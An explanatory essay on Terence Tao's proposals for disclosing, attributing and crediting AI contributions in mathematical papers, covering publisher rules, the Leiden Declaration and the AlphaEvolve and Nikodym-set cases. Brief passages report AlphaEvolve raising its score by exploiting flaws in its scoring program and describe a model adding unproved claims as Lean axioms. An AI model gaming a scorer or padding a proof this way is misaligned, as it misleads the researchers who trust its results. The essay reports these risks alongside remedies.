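# Terence Tao on crediting AI contributions in mathematical papers

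## How mathematicians give credit, and what AI changes

Terence Tao is a professor of mathematics at the University of California, Los Angeles. He works on harmonic analysis, partial differential equations, combinatorics and number theory, and in 2006 he won the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics. In recent years he has begun to use artificial intelligence (AI) regularly in his research, and he has proposed norms for how mathematicians should report what AI contributes to a paper.

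Tao's views carry weight partly because of his standing. The International Mathematical Union (IMU, 2026) thanked him and Martin Hairer for chairing its Structure Committee from 2023 to 2026. He also has to report his own use of AI and judge other people's reports of theirs. OpenAI's *Terence Tao* (2026), a profile on the ChatGPT maker's website, describes his move over about a year from cautious experiments to regular use, including images and code for a paper on the prime factors of consecutive integers. He has written papers with Google researchers about one of their systems, and he helps run online projects to which strangers send AI-generated work.

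### The customs of credit

A mathematical paper gives credit in several places. The people who did the work are named under the title, usually in alphabetical order in most branches of mathematics, so the order does not indicate who did more. Citations credit the earlier results that the argument relies on. Acknowledgements thank people who helped but did not contribute enough to be named as authors, such as a colleague who spotted a gap. All of these practices rest on priority, the convention that a theorem is credited to whoever proved it first, even if later proofs are much better.

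Mathematicians draw a fairly firm line between authors and cited sources. *Authorship in the AI Age* (2026), a post on the theoretical computer science blog Computational Complexity, says that mathematicians cite the people whose work they rely on and do not add them as authors. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026) sets out to protect several values, including that results have specific authors "who take credit for their discovery and assume responsibility for their correctness".

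Mathematicians have mostly left software out of this system of credit. An author who factored a large polynomial with a computer algebra package might mention the package briefly, but would normally not mention a search engine or typesetting program, and readers did not feel misled. These omissions did little harm because such programs carried out instructions and rarely supplied an idea that someone else might have had first.

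These customs suit small teams best. In November 2014, Tao told a panel of fellow prizewinners that mathematicians might one day work on projects with hundreds of other people, instead of alone or in twos and threes, and that computers might check the results (Hartnett, *How Terry Tao Became an Evangelist for AI in Math*, 2026). An alphabetical list of several hundred names gives a reader very little information about who did what. Mathematicians have not settled how to handle this. Thirty-two of them met at Harvard in October 2026, and one of the top recommendations in Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026) is that the field should foster large collaborations, partly by crediting people for taking part in them.

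### The tools and what they change

Tao uses the term AI loosely. Klowden and Tao (2026) apply it to a "broad spectrum of computer tools", which includes much more than chatbots. Three kinds of tools matter most for credit.

A language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, is a program trained on a vast amount of text to produce more text, including mathematical arguments that may be correct or only look correct. Google's Deep Think is a system of this kind built for longer reasoning. Tao and his coauthors have used it to analyse constructions and draft proofs.

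In Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, a language model rewrites a computer program, an automatic scorer measures how well the new version does on a given problem, and the system keeps the better versions and repeats the process. The output is typically a program that builds some mathematical object, together with its score.

A proof assistant, such as Lean, checks every step of a proof written in a formal language. Once a proof passes, readers no longer have to rely on the author's reputation or care to trust that it is correct. A person still has to confirm that the formal statement means the same thing as the informal theorem, and the Leiden Declaration names this translation as a weak point.

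The old customs for giving credit work reasonably well for proof assistants, which add certainty but few ideas. They are a poor fit for language models, because a model can supply the key step of an argument and often can't reliably explain where it came from. A human collaborator who suggests a trick can usually remember the seminar or paper behind it. Tao (2026), in *Mathematics in the Age of AI*, an essay based on his public lecture at that summer's International Congress of Mathematicians, describes current tools as opaque about how they solve problems, especially proprietary models whose workings are company secrets. The Leiden Declaration makes the related complaint that models trained on published mathematics frequently fail to cite the human work they draw together.

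The other change is in the quantity of proofs. Tao argues in the same essay that mathematics is moving from "proof scarcity" to "proof abundance", and that journals, prizes, hiring rules and the convention of priority all developed when proofs were scarce. His best evidence is a trial called First Proof. Working mathematicians contributed ten research problems whose solutions they knew but had never posted online, four AI systems attempted them, and experts refereed the answers. For seven of the ten, at least one system produced a solution that the referees judged essentially flawless or in need of only minor revision, at a cost of tens to hundreds of dollars per problem. Ten problems is a small sample, but the organisers controlled the conditions, whereas Tao warns that most public evidence about AI in mathematics comes from people who announce successes and leave out failures.

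Being first to a theorem used to be decent evidence of insight and long effort, but it is weaker evidence if a few hundred dollars may buy the same result. Tao wants less emphasis on being "first" and more on the slower work of explaining, refereeing and absorbing results. Some people who build these systems have different incentives. In September 2026, Tao published a declaration that he had signed with twenty-four other Fields Medallists (*A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, Tao 2026). They objected that AI solutions are often rushed out with no time for a proper write-up or for citing earlier work, and that this raises "severe attribution and plagiarism questions".

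### Three questions about one lemma

Complaints of this kind tend to run together three things that are better kept apart: disclosure, attribution and authorship. An invented case separates them.

Suppose a number theorist, stuck halfway through a proof, describes the obstacle to a language model. The model suggests a lemma (a small statement used to prove a larger one) but gives an incorrect argument for it. She finds a correct proof herself, uses the lemma to finish her theorem and posts the paper. A month later, a reader tells her that a 1962 paper contains the lemma with much the same proof.

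Disclosure means stating which tools she used and for what. She ought to report in her paper that a language model suggested the lemma, whether or not the lemma was new, and the reader's letter doesn't change that.

The letter does change the attribution, which is the tracing of an idea to the person, text or tool it came from. Before it arrived, she could honestly have written that the lemma came out of an exchange with a model and that she knew of no earlier source. Now she has to cite the 1962 paper, whose author has priority. She will probably never learn whether the model's training data included that paper or a later text that borrowed from it, or whether the model put the lemma together in some other way. She doesn't need to know this to settle priority, but it would help anyone trying to judge how inventive the model is.

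Authors claim credit for a theorem and take responsibility for its correctness. In this case the byline does not change. The 1962 author took no part in the new work and gets a citation. The number theorist takes credit for the theorem and has to correct any step that fails, including one she copied from the model.

If she disclosed that she had used ChatGPT but didn't mention the 1962 paper, she would still deprive someone of credit for a lemma. Citing the paper but hiding her use of ChatGPT would mislead her readers about how she works. Listing ChatGPT as an author wouldn't fix either problem.

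Mathematicians can also disclose AI use that raises no question about where an idea came from or who the author is. When the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (2026) announced its creation in a guest post on Tao's blog, Tao added a line at the top saying that the group's text was originally in a different file format and was "converted using AI".

### Why publishers do not accept an AI author

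Publishers have a definite rule on only one of the three matters, authorship. The Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), which advises journals across the sciences, issued it in February 2023, a few months after ChatGPT appeared. COPE (2023) holds that no paper may list an AI tool as an author, because a tool cannot take responsibility for the work. It adds that a tool is not a legal entity, so it cannot declare a conflict of interest or manage copyright and licences. Authors who use AI in writing a manuscript, making its images or handling its data must disclose which tool they used and how, and they remain liable for the whole paper, including the parts a tool produced. The American Mathematical Society has since adopted this text and reproduces it in *Use of Artificial Intelligence*.

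The preprint server arXiv, where most mathematicians post their papers before journal publication, has a similar policy. Authors must report significant use of AI that generates text, they should not list such a tool as an author, and each author takes full responsibility for all of a paper's contents, however they were produced. CERN Courier reports that arXiv typically holds all co-authors jointly responsible, provided that each agreed to be listed. In May 2026 arXiv introduced a one-year ban for authors whose submissions contain "incontrovertible evidence" that they did not check what a model wrote, according to Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026). Specialists in research integrity welcomed the ban but doubted that anyone could enforce it at scale.

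COPE's points about conflicts of interest and copyright depend on laws that a legislature could in principle change. The responsibility requirement is harder to meet. A journal that finds an error needs someone who will reply to its letters, withdraw the paper if necessary and suffer some loss of reputation. That is a good reason not to list a model as an author, but it doesn't settle who deserves the credit, since the rule excludes a model that had every idea in the paper as well as one that only corrected the punctuation.

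The Computational Complexity post imagines a mathematician who writes a paper by email with a student, each apparently putting in equal effort, and then discovers that the student was mostly passing the emails to ChatGPT and returning its replies. The post concludes that the student should come off the paper, but that it would feel strange for the mathematician to present it as one person's work. By custom, someone who contributed as much as ChatGPT did would be an author. Publishers don't allow ChatGPT to be listed as one, so readers can learn only from the disclosure that it supplied half of the exchange.

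Four months after COPE's statement, Tao himself predicted that "2026-level AI, when used properly, will be a trustworthy co-author" in mathematics and many other fields, a line people still quote. The prediction appeared in *Embracing change and resetting expectations* (Tao, 2023), an essay for a Microsoft anthology. He was thinking of models combined with proof checkers, internet search and symbolic mathematics packages. GPT-4, the model he had at the time, could already give a working mathematician useful hints, but the mathematics it produced often did not hold up when read line by line.

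The word here describes a partner whose contributions one can rely on. Tao does not propose in the essay that models be listed as authors, and he asks but does not answer how journals will change their publishing and referencing practices. Judging by First Proof, his forecast has held up well on ability, but "trustworthy" is more doubtful. In August 2026 he was still observing that AI-written mathematics often fails to place a result in the earlier literature, and mathematicians would stop collaborating with a human co-author who habitually did that.

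### The Leiden Declaration

The document that Tao now relies on came from within mathematics, unlike COPE's rule, which was written for every science. In September 2025, around sixty researchers and policymakers met at the Lorentz Center, a workshop venue at Leiden University in the Netherlands, to discuss the mechanisation of mathematical research. Scientific American's *Mathematicians sign declaration to rein in AI use* reports that participants decided to write a joint statement, modelled on earlier ones about open science and data management. Jim Portegies, a mathematician at Eindhoven University of Technology, led the project. The sixteen-member working group included computer scientists and historians of mathematics. One of the authors, the anthropologist Rodrigo Ochigame, recalled "a long, arduous process with a lot of lively discussion".

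The group published the Leiden Declaration on 2 June 2026. Its twenty-three recommendations are addressed to individual mathematicians, mathematical organisations and non-profit funders, and policymakers. Those for individuals include separate recommendations on the disclosure of tools, the attribution of ideas and the human character of authorship. The IMU endorsed the declaration the same day in a circular letter from its secretary general to its member organisations, *The IMU endorses the Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (Sorger, 2026). The endorsement gives the recommendations authority but does not oblige any journal to follow them.

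The declaration has wide but not unanimous support. Leiden University's *Leiden Declaration sparks global debate on the future of mathematics and AI* (2026) reports more than 2,300 signatories and an approving editorial in *Nature*. The university, which has an interest in the declaration's success, also reports that some mathematicians thought the field should embrace the technology more readily, while others wanted the text to go further. The European Mathematical Society was more reserved. In its August statement, *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026), its executive committee acknowledged a wide range of views among mathematicians and in its own discussions, but agreed that the declaration raises important and timely questions.

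Tao did not write the declaration. On the day it was published, he explained on the social network Mastodon that he had given feedback on an early version but had not belonged to the working group (Tao, 2026). He welcomed the attempt to put into words goals that mathematicians had long passed on informally from adviser to student, because AI can over-optimise the goals people state explicitly and neglect the rest. In *Mathematics in the Age of AI* he calls the declaration "an excellent starting point". Instead of proposing a full programme of his own, he quotes several of its recommendations to individual mathematicians and comments on them, beginning with the one on disclosing tools.

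## What Tao asks authors to disclose

The working group behind the Leiden Declaration asks mathematicians to disclose their use of language models, machine learning systems, proof assistants and "other mathematical software". It asks for this in a section of the paper headed "Tool and computational resource disclosure", whose exact form it expects to change. If a publisher allows referees to use AI, the group asks them to be equally open about how they used it.

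Tao had already posted his own list in October 2025 on AI-Math, a chat server, under the heading "Best practices for incorporating AI etc. in papers". Unlike the declaration, it exempts the most basic software, and it goes into more detail about what can go wrong.

### The list of October 2025

Tao asks authors to declare every substantial use of AI, apart from basic functions such as autocompletion and spell-checking. He also asks them to discuss the risks of the tools they used and the steps they took to reduce them. All of a paper's authors, he says, should take responsibility for whatever AI contributed to it.

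The first request depends on what counts as substantial. Correcting spelling doesn't affect how a reader should judge a theorem, and taking a lemma from a model clearly does, but translating a draft or searching the literature falls somewhere in between. Tao errs on the side of disclosing more, and mentions even autocompletion in the acknowledgements to his congress essay. De Bie, a mathematician at Ghent University, goes further in *On AI statements in mathematics papers* (2026). He recommends that authors who used no AI say so explicitly, since AI use is becoming the norm and readers otherwise can't tell whether a paper with no statement involved no AI or undisclosed AI.

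The request about responsibility matches the rules of COPE and arXiv, and the Leiden working group specifies that this responsibility includes the completeness and accuracy of citations. The word "all" matters most when a paper has several authors, because a mathematician who never used a chatbot is still responsible for a paragraph that a co-author's chatbot wrote. She therefore has good reason to ask her co-authors what they used before they release the paper.

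Of Tao's requests, the one about risks is unusual. COPE asks authors which tool they used and how, while Tao also asks them to explain how the tool could have misled them and what they did about it, much as an experimental scientist describes the limits of an instrument.

The mathematician Timothy Chow objected to part of this list in November 2025, in *Discussion: AI-written mathematical proofs* (Buzzard, 2025), a thread on the Lean community's chat server in which Tao also took part. Chow liked the list enough to suggest that an expanded version could gather signatures and appear in a journal of the American Mathematical Society, but he wanted to separate what authors should do from what they should write about. He argued that everyone should check references supplied by a chatbot, but that nothing is gained by stating in every paper that this was done. Mathematicians already copy references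 from each other's bibliographies without checking them, and nobody asks them for such a statement. Chow would have authors report only the checks that a reader might want to know about, such as doing an intricate calculation in two different ways.

Chow is right about the routine affirmations, because a careless author can write "we checked all references" as easily as a careful one. Describing a particular check gives the referee something to test. Chow also warned that mathematicians hate being told what to do, so a published list should not sound authoritarian.

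### The risks and their remedies

The risks Tao lists are invented references, output that nobody can reproduce, opaque proofs, hidden errors, wrongly formalized goals, exploited loopholes and buggy code. Johannes Schmitt of ETH Zurich, a member of the Leiden working group, ran into several of these in one project and documented how he dealt with them.

*Extremal descendant integrals on moduli spaces of curves* (Schmitt, 2025) studies numbers from algebraic geometry that each depend on a list of exponents with a fixed sum. An AI coding assistant found that the numbers seemed to grow as the exponents became more equal. Schmitt turned this into a conjecture and submitted it to a benchmark that tests models on research-level proofs, where OpenAI's GPT-5 proved it.

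At least one other model cited a 2018 article in the *Journal of Differential Geometry* that does not exist. Authors can catch invented references by looking them up. Schmitt also proposes marking paragraphs so readers know where to be suspicious, with an orange bar in the margin for text a model wrote and a blue one for his own.

The same benchmark shows why reproducibility is a problem. Several runs of GPT-5 and two other OpenAI models arrived at the same proof strategy, but the one run of the newer GPT-5.1 failed, and some models claimed false counterexamples. An author who reports only that "AI proved the lemma" tells readers little about what would happen if they tried it themselves. Schmitt names the models and links to example conversations, with the prompts, so readers can see what happened, although they may be unable to repeat it once a company retires the model.

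Opaque proofs are a subtler problem, because they may be entirely correct. In *Mathematical Methods and Human Thought in the Age of AI*, Klowden and Tao (2026) observe that a good human proof usually lets the reader see which steps are routine and which are crucial. They worry about "odorless" proofs that pass every formal test but give far less insight than expected. Their example is Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, whose solutions to problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad were verified by a proof assistant but contained redundant or inexplicable steps. Only a better explanation helps here, and Tao later asked authors to show that they could give an expert-level talk on their result.

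Errors are harder to find in AI-written proofs for a related reason. Experienced mathematicians often sense that something is wrong with a paper before they locate the mistake, because authors with poor intuition tend to leave superficial signs of it. Companies train models to produce text that looks like a correct proof, so the models' errors come without those signs. In Buzzard's thread, Tao suggested as a compromise that authors could formalize the one intricate part of an argument in Lean and justify the rest in the usual way. A month later, Schmitt had the combinatorial half of his proof checked in Lean, put a tick beside its lemmas, and left the geometry in ordinary prose. Anthropic's Claude wrote the Lean code in about a day, and Schmitt, who had never used Lean before, did not edit any of it.

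A formally verified proof may prove the wrong statement. Fermat's last theorem states that *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ has no solution in natural numbers when *n* is greater than 2, and mathematicians tacitly assume that the natural numbers start at 1. Klowden and Tao point out that a model that starts them at 0 can "disprove" the theorem, since *a* = 0 and *b* = *c* is a solution. Lean would accept this disproof. In a Mastodon post of February 2026, Tao noted that the danger is greatest when AI has also written the formal statement. Kim Morrison, who helps maintain Lean's mathematical library, proposed in Buzzard's thread that every AI-generated project keep its main statement in a separate short file, free of the project's own definitions, so that a reviewer can compare it with the intended theorem.

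The loopholes on Tao's list are different because they are in the proof rather than the statement. In the same post, Tao gives the example of a Lean proof that adds axioms beyond the standard three. Lean accepts axioms without proof, so a model that can't prove a claim could add the claim itself, or something that implies it, as an axiom. Authors can guard against this fairly easily because Lean will list the axioms a theorem depends on.

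To deal with buggy code, mathematicians can apply lessons from earlier computer-assisted proofs, such as that of the four colour theorem. Klowden and Tao write that such proofs eventually became acceptable because authors made a habit of publishing code that others can run, confining the computation to a few clearly stated lemmas, and including extra data that readers can use to check the output.

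### Why hidden use worries Tao

Tao argues for disclosure mainly because of what happens to the profession without it. He observes that some mathematicians find AI useful while many of their colleagues disapprove of it. Klowden and Tao expect part of the disapproval to come from a flood of AI-generated papers that are correct and new but don't improve anyone's understanding, and that damage the reputation of even careful AI use. They also report that many academics regard undisclosed AI writing as comparable to plagiarism, which has ironically led some researchers to conceal their use even further.

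That last step doesn't follow if academics condemn only undisclosed use, because an author could then avoid criticism by disclosing. Authors have a reason to hide what they did only if they expect people to think less of them even after an honest statement. Jason Rute, another participant in Buzzard's thread, described such a case. At a large mathematics conference in January 2025, he met a doctoral student who had got a key idea for his thesis problem from a language model and did not want to admit it, for fear that others would look down on him. This is only one anecdote, but it is an example of the kind of concealment Tao's argument depends on.

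Tao replied seven minutes later that if a large fraction of mathematicians use AI in secret, and their prose occasionally gives them away, the profession will find it harder to take the "moral high ground" when it denounces the mass of poor AI-generated mathematics from non-experts. He concluded that mathematicians should normalize and encourage responsible disclosure. By August 2026 he was putting it more strongly, and in his congress essay he describes authors covertly using AI to escape their peers' criticism as the scenario to avoid "at all costs".

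A referee who secretly uses ChatGPT can still find the flaw in any single amateur's proof. But there are too many submissions for volunteers to read them all, so in practice editors and referees have to turn some work away because of how its author produced it, for example because no human seems to have checked it. They can't do that with much conviction if their own colleagues turn out to be hiding similar habits.

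The argument is weaker where it relies on the risk of exposure. David Michael Roberts pointed out in the same thread that only AI-written text has telltale signs, and that brainstorming with a model leaves none. The student who took his key idea from a chatbot is very unlikely to be caught if he writes the thesis himself. Fear of being caught will therefore do least to make people disclose the contributions that matter most for credit, and mathematicians will mostly have to rely on making it easier to admit using AI.

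### The price of honesty

Being honest about AI use often isn't easy at present. Chow raised this problem when discussing a proposal by the mathematician Emily Riehl to require formal verification of AI-generated proofs, deliberately holding them to a higher standard than human ones. Chow argued that if people who admit to using a language model must spend months working with a proof assistant, and can avoid that work by lying, "we can predict what most people will do". Tao's list is much milder than Riehl's proposal, but Chow's point applies to it to some degree, because only authors who admit to using AI have to write about its risks.

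*The Disclosure Tax*, a July 2026 essay on the website of the mathematics department at Washington University in St. Louis, turns this into the most serious objection to relying on goodwill. It argues that nobody rewards a paper for being candid about its tools, while a sceptical referee may hold the admission against it, or a reader may take "AI-assisted" to mean "AI-generated". Each author is therefore better off letting others disclose first. This leads to a stable state in which everyone uses the tools and almost nobody admits it, until a scandal forces a rule on the field. The essay still favours early and precise disclosure, and argues that the penalty will fade once everyone discloses, because a statement about AI will then be as unremarkable as citing a software package.

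If disclosure became customary, it seems right that authors would no longer be penalized for admitting minor uses of AI, but this is doubtful for major uses. The essay separates help with typesetting, literature searches or checking a computation from help with the strategy of the proof, and says that authors are really anxious only about the second. If everybody disclosed AI typesetting, no one would gain by hiding it. But an author whose model found the main idea would still look more impressive if she hid this, even if every other author were honest, as long as mathematicians admire people for having ideas.

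Separating the two kinds of help is still good advice, because readers may assume the worst if a paper says only "we used AI." In *From Formulation to Articulation*, Tian and Narayanan (2026) recommend a finer division for information theory, with authors reporting the nature and extent of AI help at four stages: formulating the problem, finding the solution, verifying it and writing it up.

Mathematicians already disclose more than the essay's pessimistic equilibrium would suggest. De Bie checked every new arXiv paper in classical analysis and representation theory during one week of September 2026. Of the 152 papers, 53 (about 35 per cent) reported using AI for the mathematics itself, 8 reported using it only for such things as language or figures, and 6 stated that the authors had used none. The other 85, or 56 per cent, had no statement. De Bie thinks the true share of papers with AI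 mathematics is probably higher than a third, but his count doesn't show how many of the papers without a statement used AI.

He also wrote to all these papers' authors, about 300 people, and asked them to add or improve a statement. He had received 33 replies when he published his results, and several authors promised to add a statement when they revised their papers. Some refused on principle to name the model they had used, which is one of the first things a reader would need to judge or repeat the work.

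Springer has told the editorial board of De Bie's journal that it will require AI statements for all new submissions by the end of 2026. It will have no reliable way to check them, but authors who want to hide a model's contribution will have to write something false, and some who would have simply left it out will be unwilling to do that.

### Publishing the prompts

Tao has also suggested that authors go beyond a disclosure statement, in a culture where researchers share "the actual prompts and conversation" as well as the output. The idea came from his experiments with AlphaEvolve. In Buzzard's thread, he wrote that the record of the system's intermediate attempts, and of how he and his coauthors changed their prompts in response, was in some ways more interesting than the final results, even where those results improved on the earlier literature. He thought sharing this material might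 answer some of the criticism of AI use, though not all of it.

Tao writes in the congress essay that people who announce AI successes frequently leave out how many attempts they made, how much computing they paid for and how much a human guided the system. The records, if complete, would also help with this problem, because without them a reader who sees one elegant proof can't tell whether the model found it at once or after two hundred failures.

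Niels Voss, who uses language models much like a search engine, objected that nobody publishes a browsing history with a paper. Mathematicians cite the articles they ended up using, he said, and a full set of chats would be mostly noise. Chow added that papers have never recorded every failed approach, and that doing so would make them harder to understand. Voss agreed with Tao that the culture should move towards showing more of the process, but he did not want authors to have to publish everything. He treated whether institutions should enforce transparency as a separate question.

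Chow's complaint about clutter is easy to address, because the logs can go in an online archive while the paper stays short. Voss's complaint is harder to address. Authors who choose which conversations to share, as Schmitt did, can leave out the embarrassing ones, so readers learn little about the failures, but hardly anyone will read a complete archive. A complete archive is probably worthwhile only when the claim is about what the machine can do. A mathematician who asked a chatbot for a definition is making no such claim and can disclose the use in one sentence.

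Eric Vergo, a former Apple engineer who had moved into mathematics, spent about 100 hours having Claude produce a Lean project of more than 3,000 lines and posted the full chat history with it. He stressed that he was not proposing this as a standard. He also warned that authors can share only what companies let them see. An AI company could withdraw access to a model's reasoning or its record of actions at any time, and authors could then no longer follow a norm of full transparency, even if they wanted to.

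### Labels in a Lean project

In January 2026 Tao had to turn these ideas into a rule for other people's contributions to PrimeNumberTheorem+, a collaborative project to formalize the prime number theorem and related results in Lean. Volunteers submit proofs as pull requests, which are proposed changes to the shared code. In *Disclosure of AI tools in PRs* (Tao, 2026), he asked how contributors should indicate that AI had written all or part of a proof, and which tool they had used. One reason for labeling AI code was to let people separate it from human code when training future models. He doubted that voluntary notes would be enough, because contributors would forget to write them.

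Pietro Monticone said he already recorded, for each result, whether he had proved it by hand or had shortened a proof by Aristotle, an AI prover made by the company Harmonic. Chris Henson recommended naming the AI as a co-author in the log of changes, which Claude can do automatically. In this setting "co-author" is a label in a database and has little to do with authorship of a paper. Andrew Peterson suggested a form, with a checklist or a question about AI, that would appear whenever someone opened a pull request. This would deal with Tao's worry about forgetting.

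Alex Kontorovich, a number theorist, described a case that none of these labels fits well. He used Claude almost as often as the documentation for Lean's library, to find theorem names and remind himself of syntax, and he pasted the relevant parts of its answers into his own code. He asked whether this made the code AI-generated or whether it was still his.

Nobody in the thread answered him, and the answer seems to depend on what the label is for. A reader who wants to know who worked out the proof doesn't need a disclosure from Kontorovich, since he could have found the same names in the documentation, and his use would hardly count as substantial under Tao's October list. Someone who wants purely human code to train a model would want to know about every pasted line, however trivial. Tao had asked for the labels partly for that second purpose, so a threshold that works for papers may be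 too lax for a code library.

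## Tracing ideas to their sources in the AlphaEvolve papers

A label on a Lean proof can show which tool wrote it, but not where the idea behind it came from. Tao had faced the harder task of tracing ideas a few months earlier, when he and three colleagues gave AlphaEvolve dozens of problems and some of its output led to new theorems. *Mathematical Exploration and Discovery at Scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) reported the experiments that November.

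### Four authors and sixty-seven problems

The four authors are Bogdan Georgiev, Javier Gómez-Serrano, Tao and Adam Zsolt Wagner, in alphabetical order. Georgiev and Wagner work at Google DeepMind. The abstract names three AI tools (AlphaEvolve, Deep Think and AlphaProof) and the text describes what each did, but none is listed as an author.

The authors tried 67 problems from analysis, combinatorics, geometry and number theory. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), AlphaEvolve slightly improved the best known solution on 23 of them, matched it on 36 and fell short on the rest. They set out to report every problem they attempted, even those they tried only briefly, so readers can work out a success rate.

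The authors also write that AlphaEvolve does best on constructions that were already within reach, but that nobody had found because searching for the right combination of standard ideas would have taken too long. Gómez-Serrano told Quanta Magazine that an expert in the relevant area might have obtained any one of the results with a few months' work. With AlphaEvolve, setting up a problem usually took at most a few hours.

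They also warn about a "cheating phenomenon". AlphaEvolve sometimes raised its score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring program, for example when the program checked only at certain points whether a function was positive. The authors' remedy was to design the scoring programs more carefully. In his October list, Tao asks authors to discuss this kind of risk.

Some of the credit goes to the people who wrote the prompts. Georgiev and colleagues found that AlphaEvolve always did much better when the user was an expert on the problem, and that one insightful piece of advice almost always led to a significantly better construction. They attribute the best overall results to combining human expertise with computing power.

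This fits badly with their abstract, which presents AlphaEvolve as a tool for "autonomously discovering novel mathematical constructions". Readers who see only the abstract will give the machine more credit than the authors do in their conclusions. Many more people read abstracts than conclusions, so dividing credit carefully in the body of a paper is not enough.

### One Kakeya result and three tools

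The authors divide the credit most clearly in their work on Kakeya sets over finite fields. Here each coordinate of a point takes one of *q* values, so a space of *d* dimensions has *q*ᵈ points and each line has *q* points. A Kakeya set contains a line in every direction, and mathematicians want to know how small it can be.

In three dimensions, AlphaEvolve wrote a program that builds such a set for every prime *p* that leaves remainder 1 when divided by 4. The researchers gave the program to Deep Think, which proved that the construction works and derived a formula for its size, *p*³/4 + 7*p*²/8 − 1/8. For *p* = 13, this gives 697 of the 2,197 points. They compared the formula with the actual sizes for several primes, then used AlphaProof to turn the proof into Lean code. The improvement is small, since Boris Bukh and Ting-Wei Chao had already found sets with the same two leading terms.

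The authors record these steps separately, so a reader can see what supports each claim. In four dimensions, however, Deep Think's proof used elliptic curves and was too difficult for AlphaProof. It also gave no exact formula to compare with the computed sizes. The authors report that they had to check the proof by hand.

They also compared the four-dimensional construction with the literature. After a change of variables, it agreed exactly with Bukh and Chao's construction outside a three-dimensional part of the space and was fairly similar inside that part. This impressed the authors because they had not explicitly made Bukh and Chao's paper available to AlphaEvolve. The language model inside AlphaEvolve may still have been trained on that paper or a later one based on it. The resemblance is a good reason to cite Bukh and Chao, but it isn't enough to tell whether the model rediscovered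 their idea or reproduced it from its training data.

### How Tao's Nikodym sets came about

Tao gives a fuller account of where an idea came from in a solo paper on Nikodym sets, an offshoot of the same project. A set *N* is a Nikodym set if every point *x* of the space lies on some line whose other points all belong to *N*, whether or not *x* itself does. The whole space has this property, so the question is how many points one can delete without losing it. Tao's new result holds in three or more dimensions, and the three-dimensional case is enough to show how it works.

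AlphaEvolve first produced promising sets by deleting complicated surfaces of high degree, whose equations involve high powers of the coordinates. Deep Think had trouble analysing these sets rigorously, but it gave a heuristic argument that this method could delete about 2*q*² log *q* points, where log is the natural logarithm.

Tao then noticed that surfaces of high degree behave much like random sets, so he could replace AlphaEvolve's surfaces with random deletions. Suppose one deletes each point with probability 2 log *q* / *q*. A line through *x* has *q* − 1 other points, and the chance that all of them survive is about 1/*q*². There are about *q*² lines through *x*, so on average roughly one survives. If one deletes slightly fewer points, a standard probability argument shows that some choice of deletions leaves a surviving line through every point. This gave a rigorous proof with the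 same coefficient, 2.

He then returned to surfaces, this time using quadratic ones, the simplest curved kind. A quadratic surface has about *q*² points, and a line through a point *x* off the surface misses it about half the time, because about half of quadratic equations over a finite field have no solution. If one deletes *q*² random points instead, a line survives with probability only about 1/*e*, or 37 per cent, so quadratic surfaces destroy fewer lines for the same number of points removed. After removing *k* of these surfaces, about *q*²/2ᵏ lines through *x* should remain, which suggests that *k* can be almost (2/log 2) log *q*. That would raise the coefficient to about 2.89, which Tao conjectures is achievable.

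If *x* lies on one of the deleted surfaces, nearly every line through *x* meets that surface at a second point, so almost no lines survive. Tao solved this problem by putting back a small random share of the deleted points. He still couldn't prove the full conjecture, because his argument needs somewhat more than *q* lines to survive at a typical point, which limits him to about 1.44 log *q* surfaces. He then deleted more points at random, using up most of the surviving lines, and gained another *q*² log *q*. Together, the two steps give a coefficient of 1/log 2 + 1, or about 2.44.

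The mathematician Will Sawin gave a short proof of the crucial estimate, which shows that enough lines avoid all the quadratic surfaces. The proof compares the average number of such lines with how much that number varies. Tao credits Sawin for it in the text, and for a remark on how one might go further.

In the abstract, Tao describes the final proofs as "completely human generated" and says that output from AlphaEvolve and Deep Think inspired the initial ideas of the construction. This is a fair summary, because he took only one idea from their output, deleting surfaces, while people chose quadratic surfaces and supplied the repair and the proof. In a footnote, he adds that he found references with Gemini Deep Research, a Google tool that searches the web and writes up the results.

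The abstract doesn't mention Sawin, although his argument is part of the final proof and Deep Think's is not. Readers expect a paper to acknowledge colleagues' help in its body, but many want to know at once whether AI was involved. The abstract is therefore a good place to disclose AI use, and leaving Sawin out of it doesn't mean that Tao ranks him below the software.

Other mathematicians have already shortened his account. In *Large Point-Line Matchings and Small Nikodym Sets*, Hunter, Pohoata and colleagues (2026) write that Tao identified his construction through a combination of AlphaEvolve, Deep Think and "human guidance". This makes Tao sound as if he supervised the work, when by his own account he supplied most of the mathematics. They cite both papers and spend several paragraphs on the history, so they were not careless, but a later author who relies on that sentence alone will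 still understate Tao's share of the work.

They also improved on his result within three months. In three dimensions they delete on the order of *q*^2.1167 points, which for large *q* is far more than any constant multiple of *q*² log *q*. They started from an old argument in finite geometry by Tamás Szőnyi.

### A construction that was already known

The two-dimensional theorem in Tao's paper is harder to attribute. Aart Blokhuis and seven colleagues had already published a construction in 2015 for the case where *q* is a perfect square. It gives Nikodym sets in the plane with about *q*² − *q*^(3/2) points, with an error of order *q* log *q*.

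Georgiev and colleagues report two runs of AlphaEvolve on this problem. In the first, they gave it no hints, and it deleted only about *q* log *q* points. In the second, they told it that a set of the known size was possible. It immediately did much better, and eventually found several constructions of that size. They had not told it how to build the set, but the hint came from other mathematicians' published work. A reader who learned only that AlphaEvolve found the construction would not know how much the hint had helped.

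In one group of constructions, AlphaEvolve deleted parallel parabolas from the plane. Deep Think analysed these with the Weil bound, a standard tool for counting solutions to equations over finite fields, and obtained an error of order *q*^(5/4) log *q*. Tao replaced this step with a random construction and reduced the error to *q* log *q*, which matches the earlier result.

A reader, Ferdinand Ihringer, then pointed Tao to references showing that the construction was a special case of known work. The deleted parabolas, together with one point at infinity, form a unital, which finite geometers have studied for decades. In 1992, R. D. Baker and G. L. Ebert had described a family of unitals that includes this one. Blokhuis and his colleagues had also already used a random step similar to Tao's, and theirs works for any unital. Much of their paper concerns a different, classical unital, so it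 was easy to miss that their method also covered the parabolas.

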